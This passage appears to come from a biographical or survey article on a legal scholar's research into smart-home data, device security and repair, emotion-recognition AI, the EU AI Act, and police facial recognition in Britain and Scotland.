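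Household data also tends to concern several people, so one person's request to move it can affect the rest of the family. Urquhart and colleagues compared five systems for managing personal data, including the Databox, and found no technical solution to this problem. They also opposed treating data as property that people can sell, because poorer households might feel pressure to trade away intimate details, such as their energy use.

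They concluded that companies should analyse data locally and collect so little that people would rarely need portability. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because a household replacing its Databox would still need to move years of data to another system.

EU law has since gone further than Article 20. The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, lets users of connected products obtain the data those products generate, personal or not, and send it to another company. Makers must also build direct access into products that reach the market after 12 September 2026, where this is relevant and technically feasible. The Act still excludes inferred data, so it gives the thermostat's owner no right to the heating schedule. The Data Act does not apply in the UK, which has kept the Article 20 right in its own law. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create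 further data-sharing schemes for particular sectors.

### Defence Against Dark Artefacts

McAuley led Defence Against Dark Artefacts (DADA), a project on smart-home security that ran from September 2018 to January 2022. Crabtree and Urquhart were among the other investigators, and the partners included BT, Cisco and the British intelligence agency GCHQ. The "dark artefacts" were household devices that attackers could turn against their owners. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Defence Against Dark Artefacts* lists the project's assumptions: companies stop providing security updates, new threats keep emerging, and the public will never become experts in network security.

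The team designed a system that monitors a home network for vulnerable devices and unusual behaviour. It can compare a device's traffic with a profile of what the device should be doing, then offer the householder options such as blocking the device. Urquhart also led the development of a board game that taught developers about threats to smart homes, according to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *New board game highlighting findings from smart home security research*.

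His legal work for the project examined who is responsible for security at home. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, but Urquhart and Chen showed that the EU's Court of Justice had interpreted this exemption narrowly. In *Ryneš* (2014), the court ruled that it did not cover a homeowner's security camera that also filmed a public space. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the court ruled that a website operator that added a Facebook "Like" button was jointly responsible for the data the button sent to Facebook.

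Urquhart and Chen saw a similarity with smart homes, where a company designs the data collection and a householder switches it on. They concluded that some householders could become "domestic data controllers", with legal duties to their family and guests. For instance, a teenager might ask a parent to delete footage from the family camera, and the parent might have to show that the footage was secure.

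The argument is strongest for cameras that film the street or a neighbour's garden, where there is a direct precedent. It is weaker for a thermostat inside the home, because *Fashion ID* concerned a business and its website. Urquhart and Chen acknowledged the uncertainty, but noted that the exemption does not protect the company that made the device, even where it protects the householder.

Urquhart and Chen also doubted that ordinary accountability measures would suit a family, since few people would audit their partner's passwords. They cite research by Christine Geeng and Franziska Roesner which found that the person who installs a smart device is usually a man and often ends up controlling what others can do with it. Other studies in their review described people using such control to monitor or threaten their partners. Making the installer legally responsible for everyone's data could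 strengthen that person's position. Urquhart and Chen wanted manufacturers to provide usable security tools and accounts that reflect how people share a home. Manufacturers should bear most of the burden because they design the devices and can update them.

Recent product law also places the main duties on manufacturers. Since 29 April 2024, UK rules have banned universal default passwords on consumer devices and required manufacturers to publish a contact for reporting security flaws and a minimum period for security updates. The rules do not set the length of that period. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act generally requires at least five years of security support, or less if people are likely to use the product for a shorter time. Its duty to report actively exploited flaws began on 11 September 2026, but most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027. Neither law will do much for the older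 devices already in people's homes, so the kind of monitoring that DADA developed is still useful.

### The right to repair smart devices

A smart speaker can become useless when its maker stops updating the software or closes the online service, even if every part still works. Traditional repair law concentrates on spare parts and manuals. *The Repair Shop 2049* (Stead, Pilling and colleagues, 2023), a pilot study by project members at Lancaster and a workshop in Blackburn, described the repair legislation of the time as failing to account for smart devices.

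Urquhart's project Fixing the Future examined this problem between 2022 and 2025, particularly in poorer households, which can't easily replace a device that stops working. The annual report, Fixing the Future (2024), found the relevant duties scattered across ecodesign, cybersecurity, data protection and consumer law. Product designers told the team that they could make more sustainable products but that their employers often didn't ask them to, because of cost, time and competition. If they are right, teaching designers the law will have limited effect unless it also changes what their employers want.

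Workshops with industry, policymakers and local communities identified other obstacles. Repairers worried about liability and about voiding a customer's warranty, sometimes just by opening a device to find the fault. Free repair cafés faced their own legal and safety problems. Some participants feared that making devices easier to repair would make them less durable. The team also took a pop-up repair shop to festivals, where visitors soldered electronic badges. It began work on preserving digital repair manuals in case manufacturers went out of business.

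The Right to Repair cards adapted the method of Urquhart's earlier data protection cards to a wider body of law. *The Right to Repair (R2R) cards* (2024) describes a deck based on 25 UK and EU laws and standards, from which the team drew 90 requirements on repair, cybersecurity, environmental design, consumer rights and data. The team evaluated the deck in workshops with 37 participants. Horizon Digital Economy Research (2024) had invited designers, engineers, product managers, lawyers, repairers, students and academics to take part.

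The workshops assessed how useful the cards were for thinking about legal duties and moving towards more sustainable design. The group was larger and more varied than those for the earlier decks, but the workshops still couldn't show whether a manufacturer would go on to build a better device. The cards are also likely to date quickly, since the EU adopted a new repair directive in June 2024, five months after Horizon's call for participants.

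Member states had until 31 July 2026 to apply that directive. It requires manufacturers to repair certain products for a reasonable price even after the legal guarantee ends, and restricts contract terms, hardware and software that obstruct repair. The products covered include phones, tablets, televisions, fridges and washing machines, but not smart speakers. Separate EU rules, in force since June 2025, require manufacturers to supply important spare parts for phones and tablets for seven years after a model leaves the market.

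UK law is narrower. Rules from 2021 require manufacturers of some products, including televisions, fridges, dishwashers and washing machines, to supply spare parts and repair information. Ugo Vallauri of the Restart Project, a repair campaign, told ITPro in *Will Britain’s “right to repair” law fix anything?* that this duty lasts seven to ten years after a product leaves the market. The rules do not cover phones or laptops. The owner of an abandoned smart speaker therefore has no specific right to repair in either system, and has to rely on general consumer law or the manufacturer's published update period.

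### *Accountable Design*

Cambridge University Press published Urquhart's book on these subjects, *Accountable Design*, in November 2026, according to Edinburgh Law School. Urquhart (2026) proposes that designers and lawyers work together to bring the legal values of privacy, security, trust and safety into human-centred design, which starts from the people who will use a product. Accountability therefore has a broader meaning in the book than in the 2018 paper, where it came from one article of the GDPR.

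He uses "clever computing" to mean Internet of Things systems that use AI, and was already using the term in a February 2024 talk for the University of New South Wales. The book has three case studies, on homes, cities and biometrics (the measurement of people's bodies or behaviour). iHub's *Accountable Design* (2026), the abstract of a talk for a research centre at Radboud University in the Netherlands, describes a combination of empirical studies, design research, legal analysis and HCI. The book also presents design methods and a general framework for applying the approach.

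A framework for all three settings has to account for large differences in how much choice people have. A householder can refuse an app on the Databox or unplug a speaker, although a guest or a teenager may have less say. Somebody walking past a camera in a city usually can't refuse, so an interface that asks for permission is of little use there. Designers can still limit what the camera collects, but whether to install it is a decision for the city and the law.

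## AI that reads emotions and faces

Emotional AI, also called affective computing, infers people's feelings from their faces, voices, bodies or behaviour. Urquhart has worked on it mainly with Andrew McStay, Professor of Technology and Society at Bangor University in Wales. McStay directs the Emotional AI Lab, an international group that studies the ethical, social and cultural effects of these systems, and Urquhart is one of its investigators. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Emotional AI*, both of the lab's major projects involved Japanese researchers, and the first held workshops in Tokyo and London. McStay has since worked on technical standards and chaired one on emulated empathy, IEEE 7014.1-2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Andrew McStay*.

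### Why the readings are disputed

An emotional AI system detects a signal, such as a facial movement, a tone of voice, a heart rate or the electrical conductivity of the skin. Machine learning software then labels the signal as an emotional state, such as anger. A shop might use the result to change an advertisement, or a manager might use it to lower an employee's rating.

Many systems that read faces rely on the theory of basic emotions, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen developed around 1970. It links a small set of emotions to recognisable expressions. The weak step is inferring the feeling from the expression. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded in a 2019 review that similar facial movements can accompany more than one emotion. Someone scowling at a departure board may be angry or may be struggling to read it. McStay (2020), in *Emotional AI, soft biometrics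 and the surveillance of emotional life*, thought the AI Now Institute's comparison of the technique with phrenology was extreme, but treated inferring feelings from expressions as the technique's key problem.

The industry can respond by collecting more context. In *This time with feeling?* (2019), McStay and Urquhart examined a move towards appraisal theories, which explain an emotion by how a person judges a situation. The camera at the departure board would do better if it also had data showing that the train was cancelled and that the passenger's pulse had risen. They argued that fixing the technology would therefore make it more invasive. This is probably the most useful point in their early work, because an objection based only on inaccuracy becomes weaker as the systems improve. In *This time with feeling, the failure of facial coding and what next* (2019), McStay observed that many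 people had been quick to call facial coding a pseudoscience, but few had considered what the industry's remedies would involve.

### What data protection law missed in public places

The 2019 paper examined what EU law meant for emotion sensing outside the home. The GDPR applies to data that identifies people or singles them out. If a system uses biometric data to identify somebody, the operator also needs a special justification, which for commercial emotional AI is usually explicit consent. Heart rates and similar readings can count as health data, which has the same protection, but a facial expression on its own generally doesn't.

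The gap concerns systems that read emotions without identifying anyone. An advertising screen at a station could estimate the mood of each morning's commuters, store only the totals and change its adverts to suit. McStay pointed out that the GDPR does not mention emotions and does not cover data that can't single anybody out. The commuters could still be treated differently from people elsewhere in the city because of data they had no control over. He therefore wanted the law to protect the privacy of groups as well as individuals, and to treat reading emotions as a question of dignity.

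The gap may be smaller than developers suggest. A camera has to capture a face before software can discard it, and that brief capture may count as processing personal data. But a commuter would find it hard to prove what the screen did, and the GDPR's rights of access and erasure are of little use when only a daily total is kept.

### The call-centre study

*Working with Affective Computing* (Urquhart, Laffer and Miranda, 2022) is set in a workplace. Alex Laffer was then a researcher at Bangor, and Diana Miranda studies surveillance and policing at the University of Stirling. They ran ten online workshops with 46 members of the UK public: 13 people aged 65 or over, 12 aged 18 to 34, ten disabled people and 11 from ethnic minorities.

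The participants worked through a design fiction in which a manager emails call-centre staff to announce AffecTech, a system that monitors their voices and other body signals during sales calls. It gives instant feedback and keeps records for staff evaluations. Two colleagues in the story have tried it, and one likes it while the other doesn't. Urquhart and colleagues included both opinions to avoid pushing participants towards one answer.

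Some participants thought AffecTech could show staff where to improve, help them with difficult customers and reduce favouritism. One preferred its feedback to a supervisor's because she could question it without seeming to challenge the supervisor's authority. The older participants were the most positive about help with difficult customers.

Most participants, however, were ambivalent or hostile. They expected constant alerts to distract people and add to the pressure of the job, and they feared that managers would use the scores to dismiss staff, perhaps by automatic email. Several objected to the lack of trust, and one said, "Trust your employee or get another employee". One participant suggested a "no detriment policy", under which employers could use the system only to an employee's benefit. Others doubted that it would recognise dry humour. The disabled groups worried most about mental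 health, since somebody with anxiety might do the job well until a machine began scoring how they sounded.

Women seemed more critical than men, but Urquhart and colleagues did not design the groups to test this and warned that other differences might explain it. The participants were also reacting to a story. After using such a system for a year, people might have grown accustomed to it or found problems that nobody in the workshops imagined.

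According to the legal analysis, existing law would give these workers only partial protection. An employer can rarely rely on consent, because staff may not feel free to refuse. It can claim that the monitoring is necessary for the employment contract or for its legitimate interests, but it has to show this and, for legitimate interests, weigh the monitoring against the workers' interests. Before using AffecTech, an employer would probably also have to complete a data protection impact assessment, which is a written study of the risks. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights also protects some privacy at work, as the European Court of Human Rights held in *Bărbulescu v Romania*.

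Urquhart and colleagues saw more promise in a proposed EU directive on platform work, such as driving for Uber. It would stop platforms from processing data about workers' emotional states. The EU adopted the directive, including this ban, in 2024, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to apply it. The directive would not help ordinary call-centre staff.

### Toys, deepfakes and manipulation

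The same 46 people also discussed emotional AI in homes, cars, toys and social media. Vian Bakir, a professor at Bangor, led the analysis of what they said about manipulation. *On manipulation by emotional AI* (Bakir, Laffer and colleagues, 2024) combines the workshops with a national survey. McStay, Miranda and Urquhart were also on the team.

Bakir and colleagues defined manipulation as undermining a person's freedom to choose, reflect and deliberate. Participants raised it mainly about two of the stories. In one, a friend shares a video of dancing polar bears that leads to a deepfake of David Attenborough. In the other, a toy dinosaur responds to a child's face and voice and sends the parents advice. Participants feared that the toy's maker would use a child's reactions to sell more products, or make parents feel inadequate.

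The survey company ICM then questioned 2,068 UK adults between 29 June and 1 July 2022. The survey covered ten uses of emotional AI, and two of them concerned manipulation:

| Statement | Comfortable | Don't know | Uncomfortable or concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes and bots could promote political and social causes | 19% | 22% | 59% |
| They would make it harder to know what is real | 9% | 19% | 72% |
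| They would make it harder to know what is popular | 7% | 21% | 73% |
| An emotion-reading toy sounds like fun | 38% | 28% | 34% |
| The toy might say or advise the wrong things | 13% | 24% | 63% |
| Others might get the child's emotion data | 9% | 22% | 68% |

Age made the largest difference. Among people aged 25 to 34, 34% were comfortable with deepfakes and bots promoting causes, compared with 5% of those aged 75 or over.

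The toy results are more relevant because deepfakes and bots can spread without reading anybody's emotions, so the first three rows mostly measure worry about online deception. Bakir and colleagues acknowledged that the phrase "digital manipulation tools" in the questions may have sounded more negative than they intended, and that some of the toy questions combined several concerns. Bangor University's *Emotional AI in Cities* lists the workshop transcripts and survey data as public datasets, so other researchers can check the interpretation.

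The survey shows that people fear manipulation but doesn't show that it works. Bakir and colleagues acknowledge this, citing experiments on Meta's platforms during the 2020 US election in which changing users' feeds for three months greatly affected what they did online but had no measurable effect on their political attitudes.

They nevertheless recommended precaution. They wanted regulators to put protection ahead of innovation where a company covertly exploits people's weaknesses. They doubted that media literacy lessons, warning labels or content moderation would be enough to address emotional profiling that damages people's ability to think rationally. They also proposed that regulators encourage platforms that hold people's attention without automated emotion profiling. This would challenge the business model of the largest social media companies, and the paper does not explain how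 a British regulator could do it. According to the Emotional AI Lab, Urquhart co-wrote the wider project's 2024 final report, *Can we live well with Emotional AI? It depends*.

### Trustworthiness as risk management

Urquhart's work on the EU AI Act belongs partly to a different programme, Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, which was a UK research effort to make systems such as voice assistants and aircraft autopilots safe and reliable. Subramanian Ramamoorthy led Edinburgh's part, which concerned governance. Urquhart and the legal scholar Burkhard Schafer studied its legal and social side, and Urquhart led the work towards a "trustworthy by design toolkit", according to the University of Edinburgh's *Cross-Disciplinary Research Team Aims to Ensure the Trustworthiness of Machine Decision-Making*.

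*Legal Provocations for HCI in the Design and Development* (2022), which Urquhart wrote with Crabtree and Crabtree's colleague Glenn McGarry, examined the European Commission's 2021 draft of the Act. The draft sorted AI by risk. It banned a few uses, imposed detailed duties on high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, and placed few requirements on the rest.

Discussions of trustworthy AI had previously relied mostly on ethical principles, such as fairness and respect for autonomy. Urquhart and colleagues argued that the draft replaced these with a narrower legal test, under which a system would be trustworthy if its provider had managed the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and could prove it. This would make trustworthiness easier to enforce, and a company could no longer meet the requirement by publishing a list of values.

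They then went through the duties and identified work for HCI in each:

| Duty | What the draft required | Work for HCI |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Training data that suits the people and place concerned, checked for errors and bias | Study how people can understand and control the use of data |
| Testing | Tests against set thresholds, including for foreseeable misuse | Write realistic scenarios of attack and misuse |
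| Risk management | Reduce risks before sale and monitor the system afterwards | Test usability beforehand and do fieldwork once people use the system |
| Records | Automatic logs and detailed technical documents | Help design systems that can demonstrate their own compliance |
| Human oversight | Tools that let people understand, override and stop the system | Design interfaces around the operator's actual job |

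Their example for risk management was an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease. Researchers who observed it in clinics found that workflow, infrastructure and local culture affected how well it worked, effects that laboratory tests would probably have missed.

Urquhart and colleagues gave most attention to the duty of human oversight. They wrote of the draft law that "[a]ction not explanation is imperative", whereas many computer scientists had assumed that it would mainly require AI to explain its decisions. An operator needs to understand a system well enough to prevent harm, and explanation is useful as far as it helps with that.

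Suppose police cameras at a station flag a passer-by as a possible match for a wanted man. Under the draft, the operator would have to know the system's limits, perhaps that it performs badly in poor light, and be able to interpret its score. They would also have to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much, and be able to dismiss the alert or stop the system. At least two people would have to confirm the identification before anyone acted on it.

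The operator needs both photographs large enough to see clearly, enough time to compare them and a quick way to tell officers on the concourse to stand down. A technical account of how the software compared the faces would help very little. If the second checker can see the first one's answer, they may simply agree with it, so the screen could hide that answer until both have decided. Designers would find such problems by watching a control room at work and testing prototypes with its staff, and Urquhart and colleagues thought HCI could contribute this kind of work.

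They had two main reservations about the draft. A company could complete every step and still build something that violated fundamental rights, because the duties mostly described good engineering. The draft also gave no rights to the people these systems are used on. It treated the passer-by at the station as someone to protect, but gave them no way to challenge the system under the Act.

### What the final AI Act changed

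The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 is stricter on emotional AI than the draft these papers discussed. The draft treated most commercial emotion recognition as low risk and required little more than telling people about it. Europe's data protection authorities wanted a general ban with exceptions for health and research. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed banning emotion recognition at work and in education, and the final Act includes such a ban.

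Since 2 February 2025 it has been illegal in the EU to sell or use AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. AffecTech would therefore be illegal in a call centre there. The European Commission interprets the safety exception narrowly in its guidelines, so an employer can't rely on it for general monitoring of stress. But the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, so it doesn't apply to software that infers mood from the text of staff emails. It also doesn't stop a call centre from analysing its customers' emotions.

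The safety exception could be difficult to apply in vehicles. For *In cars (are we really safest of all?)*, McStay and Urquhart (2022) interviewed 13 experts about systems that monitor drivers. One expert thought the aim of saving lives would push the market forward, while another called the idea of detecting road rage "dumb". The Act does not count tiredness as an emotion, so a lorry company can use a camera that detects a drowsy driver. A camera that detects anger is harder to classify. A lorry is a workplace, and *AI governance for automotive from type approval to the EU AI Act*, a guide from the compliance company Modulos, lists emotion inference in commercial cabins as a banned use. The manufacturer would have to show that it needed to detect anger for safety, and the dispute over whether faces reveal anger makes that difficult.

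Outside work and education, emotion recognition is now generally high-risk. The duties in *Legal Provocations* were due to apply to it from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed them. Modulos gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in vehicles.

The final Act also addresses part of the complaint about rights. People can complain to a regulator, and can ask for an explanation of some significant decisions that rely on high-risk AI. Public bodies and certain companies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such systems. However, the Act does not give individuals a claim for compensation.

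McStay's station screen remains a problem under the Act. The Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR, because the data does not have to confirm who somebody is, but it must still be personal data. An operator could still argue that its mood totals are not personal data. The Act also bans some manipulative AI, including systems that exploit children's vulnerabilities, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A toy that persuades a family to buy another toy would probably not be banned.

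The Act doesn't protect workers in Britain, so an Edinburgh call centre could still install AffecTech if it satisfied data protection, equality and employment law. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Data on our minds* (2024) called the existing patchwork of worker protections insufficient. The Information Commissioner's Office warned companies about emotional AI in 2022 but did not ban it.

### Facial recognition and the police

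Facial recognition compares a face with stored images to identify a person, whereas emotional AI tries to infer what the person feels. In live facial recognition, cameras scan everybody who passes and compare their faces with a watchlist. The science behind facial recognition is firmer, since a match is either right or wrong, so the argument is more about power than about validity.

In *Policing faces* (2022), Urquhart and Miranda studied British police use of facial recognition through legal analysis and interviews with 26 frontline officers. The officers were sceptical about the systems then in use but more hopeful about future ones. Urquhart and Miranda also considered what would happen if police added emotion recognition to their cameras, and offered ten practical lessons for forces.

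In the leading British case, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully on Ed Bridges, a Cardiff campaigner. Officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras, and the force had not done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias. But the court rejected the argument that the intrusion on Bridges was out of proportion to the benefits, and it did not rule out police use of the technology under better rules.

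Supporters say facial recognition finds wanted or missing people in crowds where officers with printed photographs would miss them, and that the system can delete everyone else's data almost at once. Opponents reply that it checks the identities of thousands of innocent people and may discourage them from attending protests. Accuracy depends partly on how a police force sets the system. The National Physical Laboratory's 2023 tests of software used by the Metropolitan Police found no significant racial difference in false matches at stricter settings, but more false matches for black people at looser ones. This counters the claim that bias is unavoidable, but it also means the public has to rely on the police to choose the right setting.

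Scotland has been more cautious than England and Wales. In February 2020 a Scottish Parliament committee found no justification for Police Scotland to invest in live facial recognition, and the force did not introduce it. Police Scotland does compare images from investigations with custody photographs after the event. By 2025 it was reconsidering live use and had begun a public discussion with its oversight body and the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, but had not deployed the cameras.

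According to Edinburgh Law School, Urquhart's current project looks at how to design the governance of live facial recognition in Scotland with the people involved. It runs from 2026 to 2027 and is funded by the Scottish Institute for Policing Research. Co-design is useful for questions such as who may go on a watchlist and how long an alert should last. It would be less convincing if participants could only improve the rules and not say that Scotland should do without the cameras.

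The Swedish Research Council will fund a second project, on privacy and algorithmic surveillance in law enforcement, from 2027 to 2030. The AI Act applies to Swedish police and bans live facial recognition by law enforcement in public places, except for listed purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Those uses generally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The final Act also lets EU or national law waive the two-person check for police where it would be disproportionate, so some of the control rooms that most need the safeguard in *Legal Provocations* may not have it.
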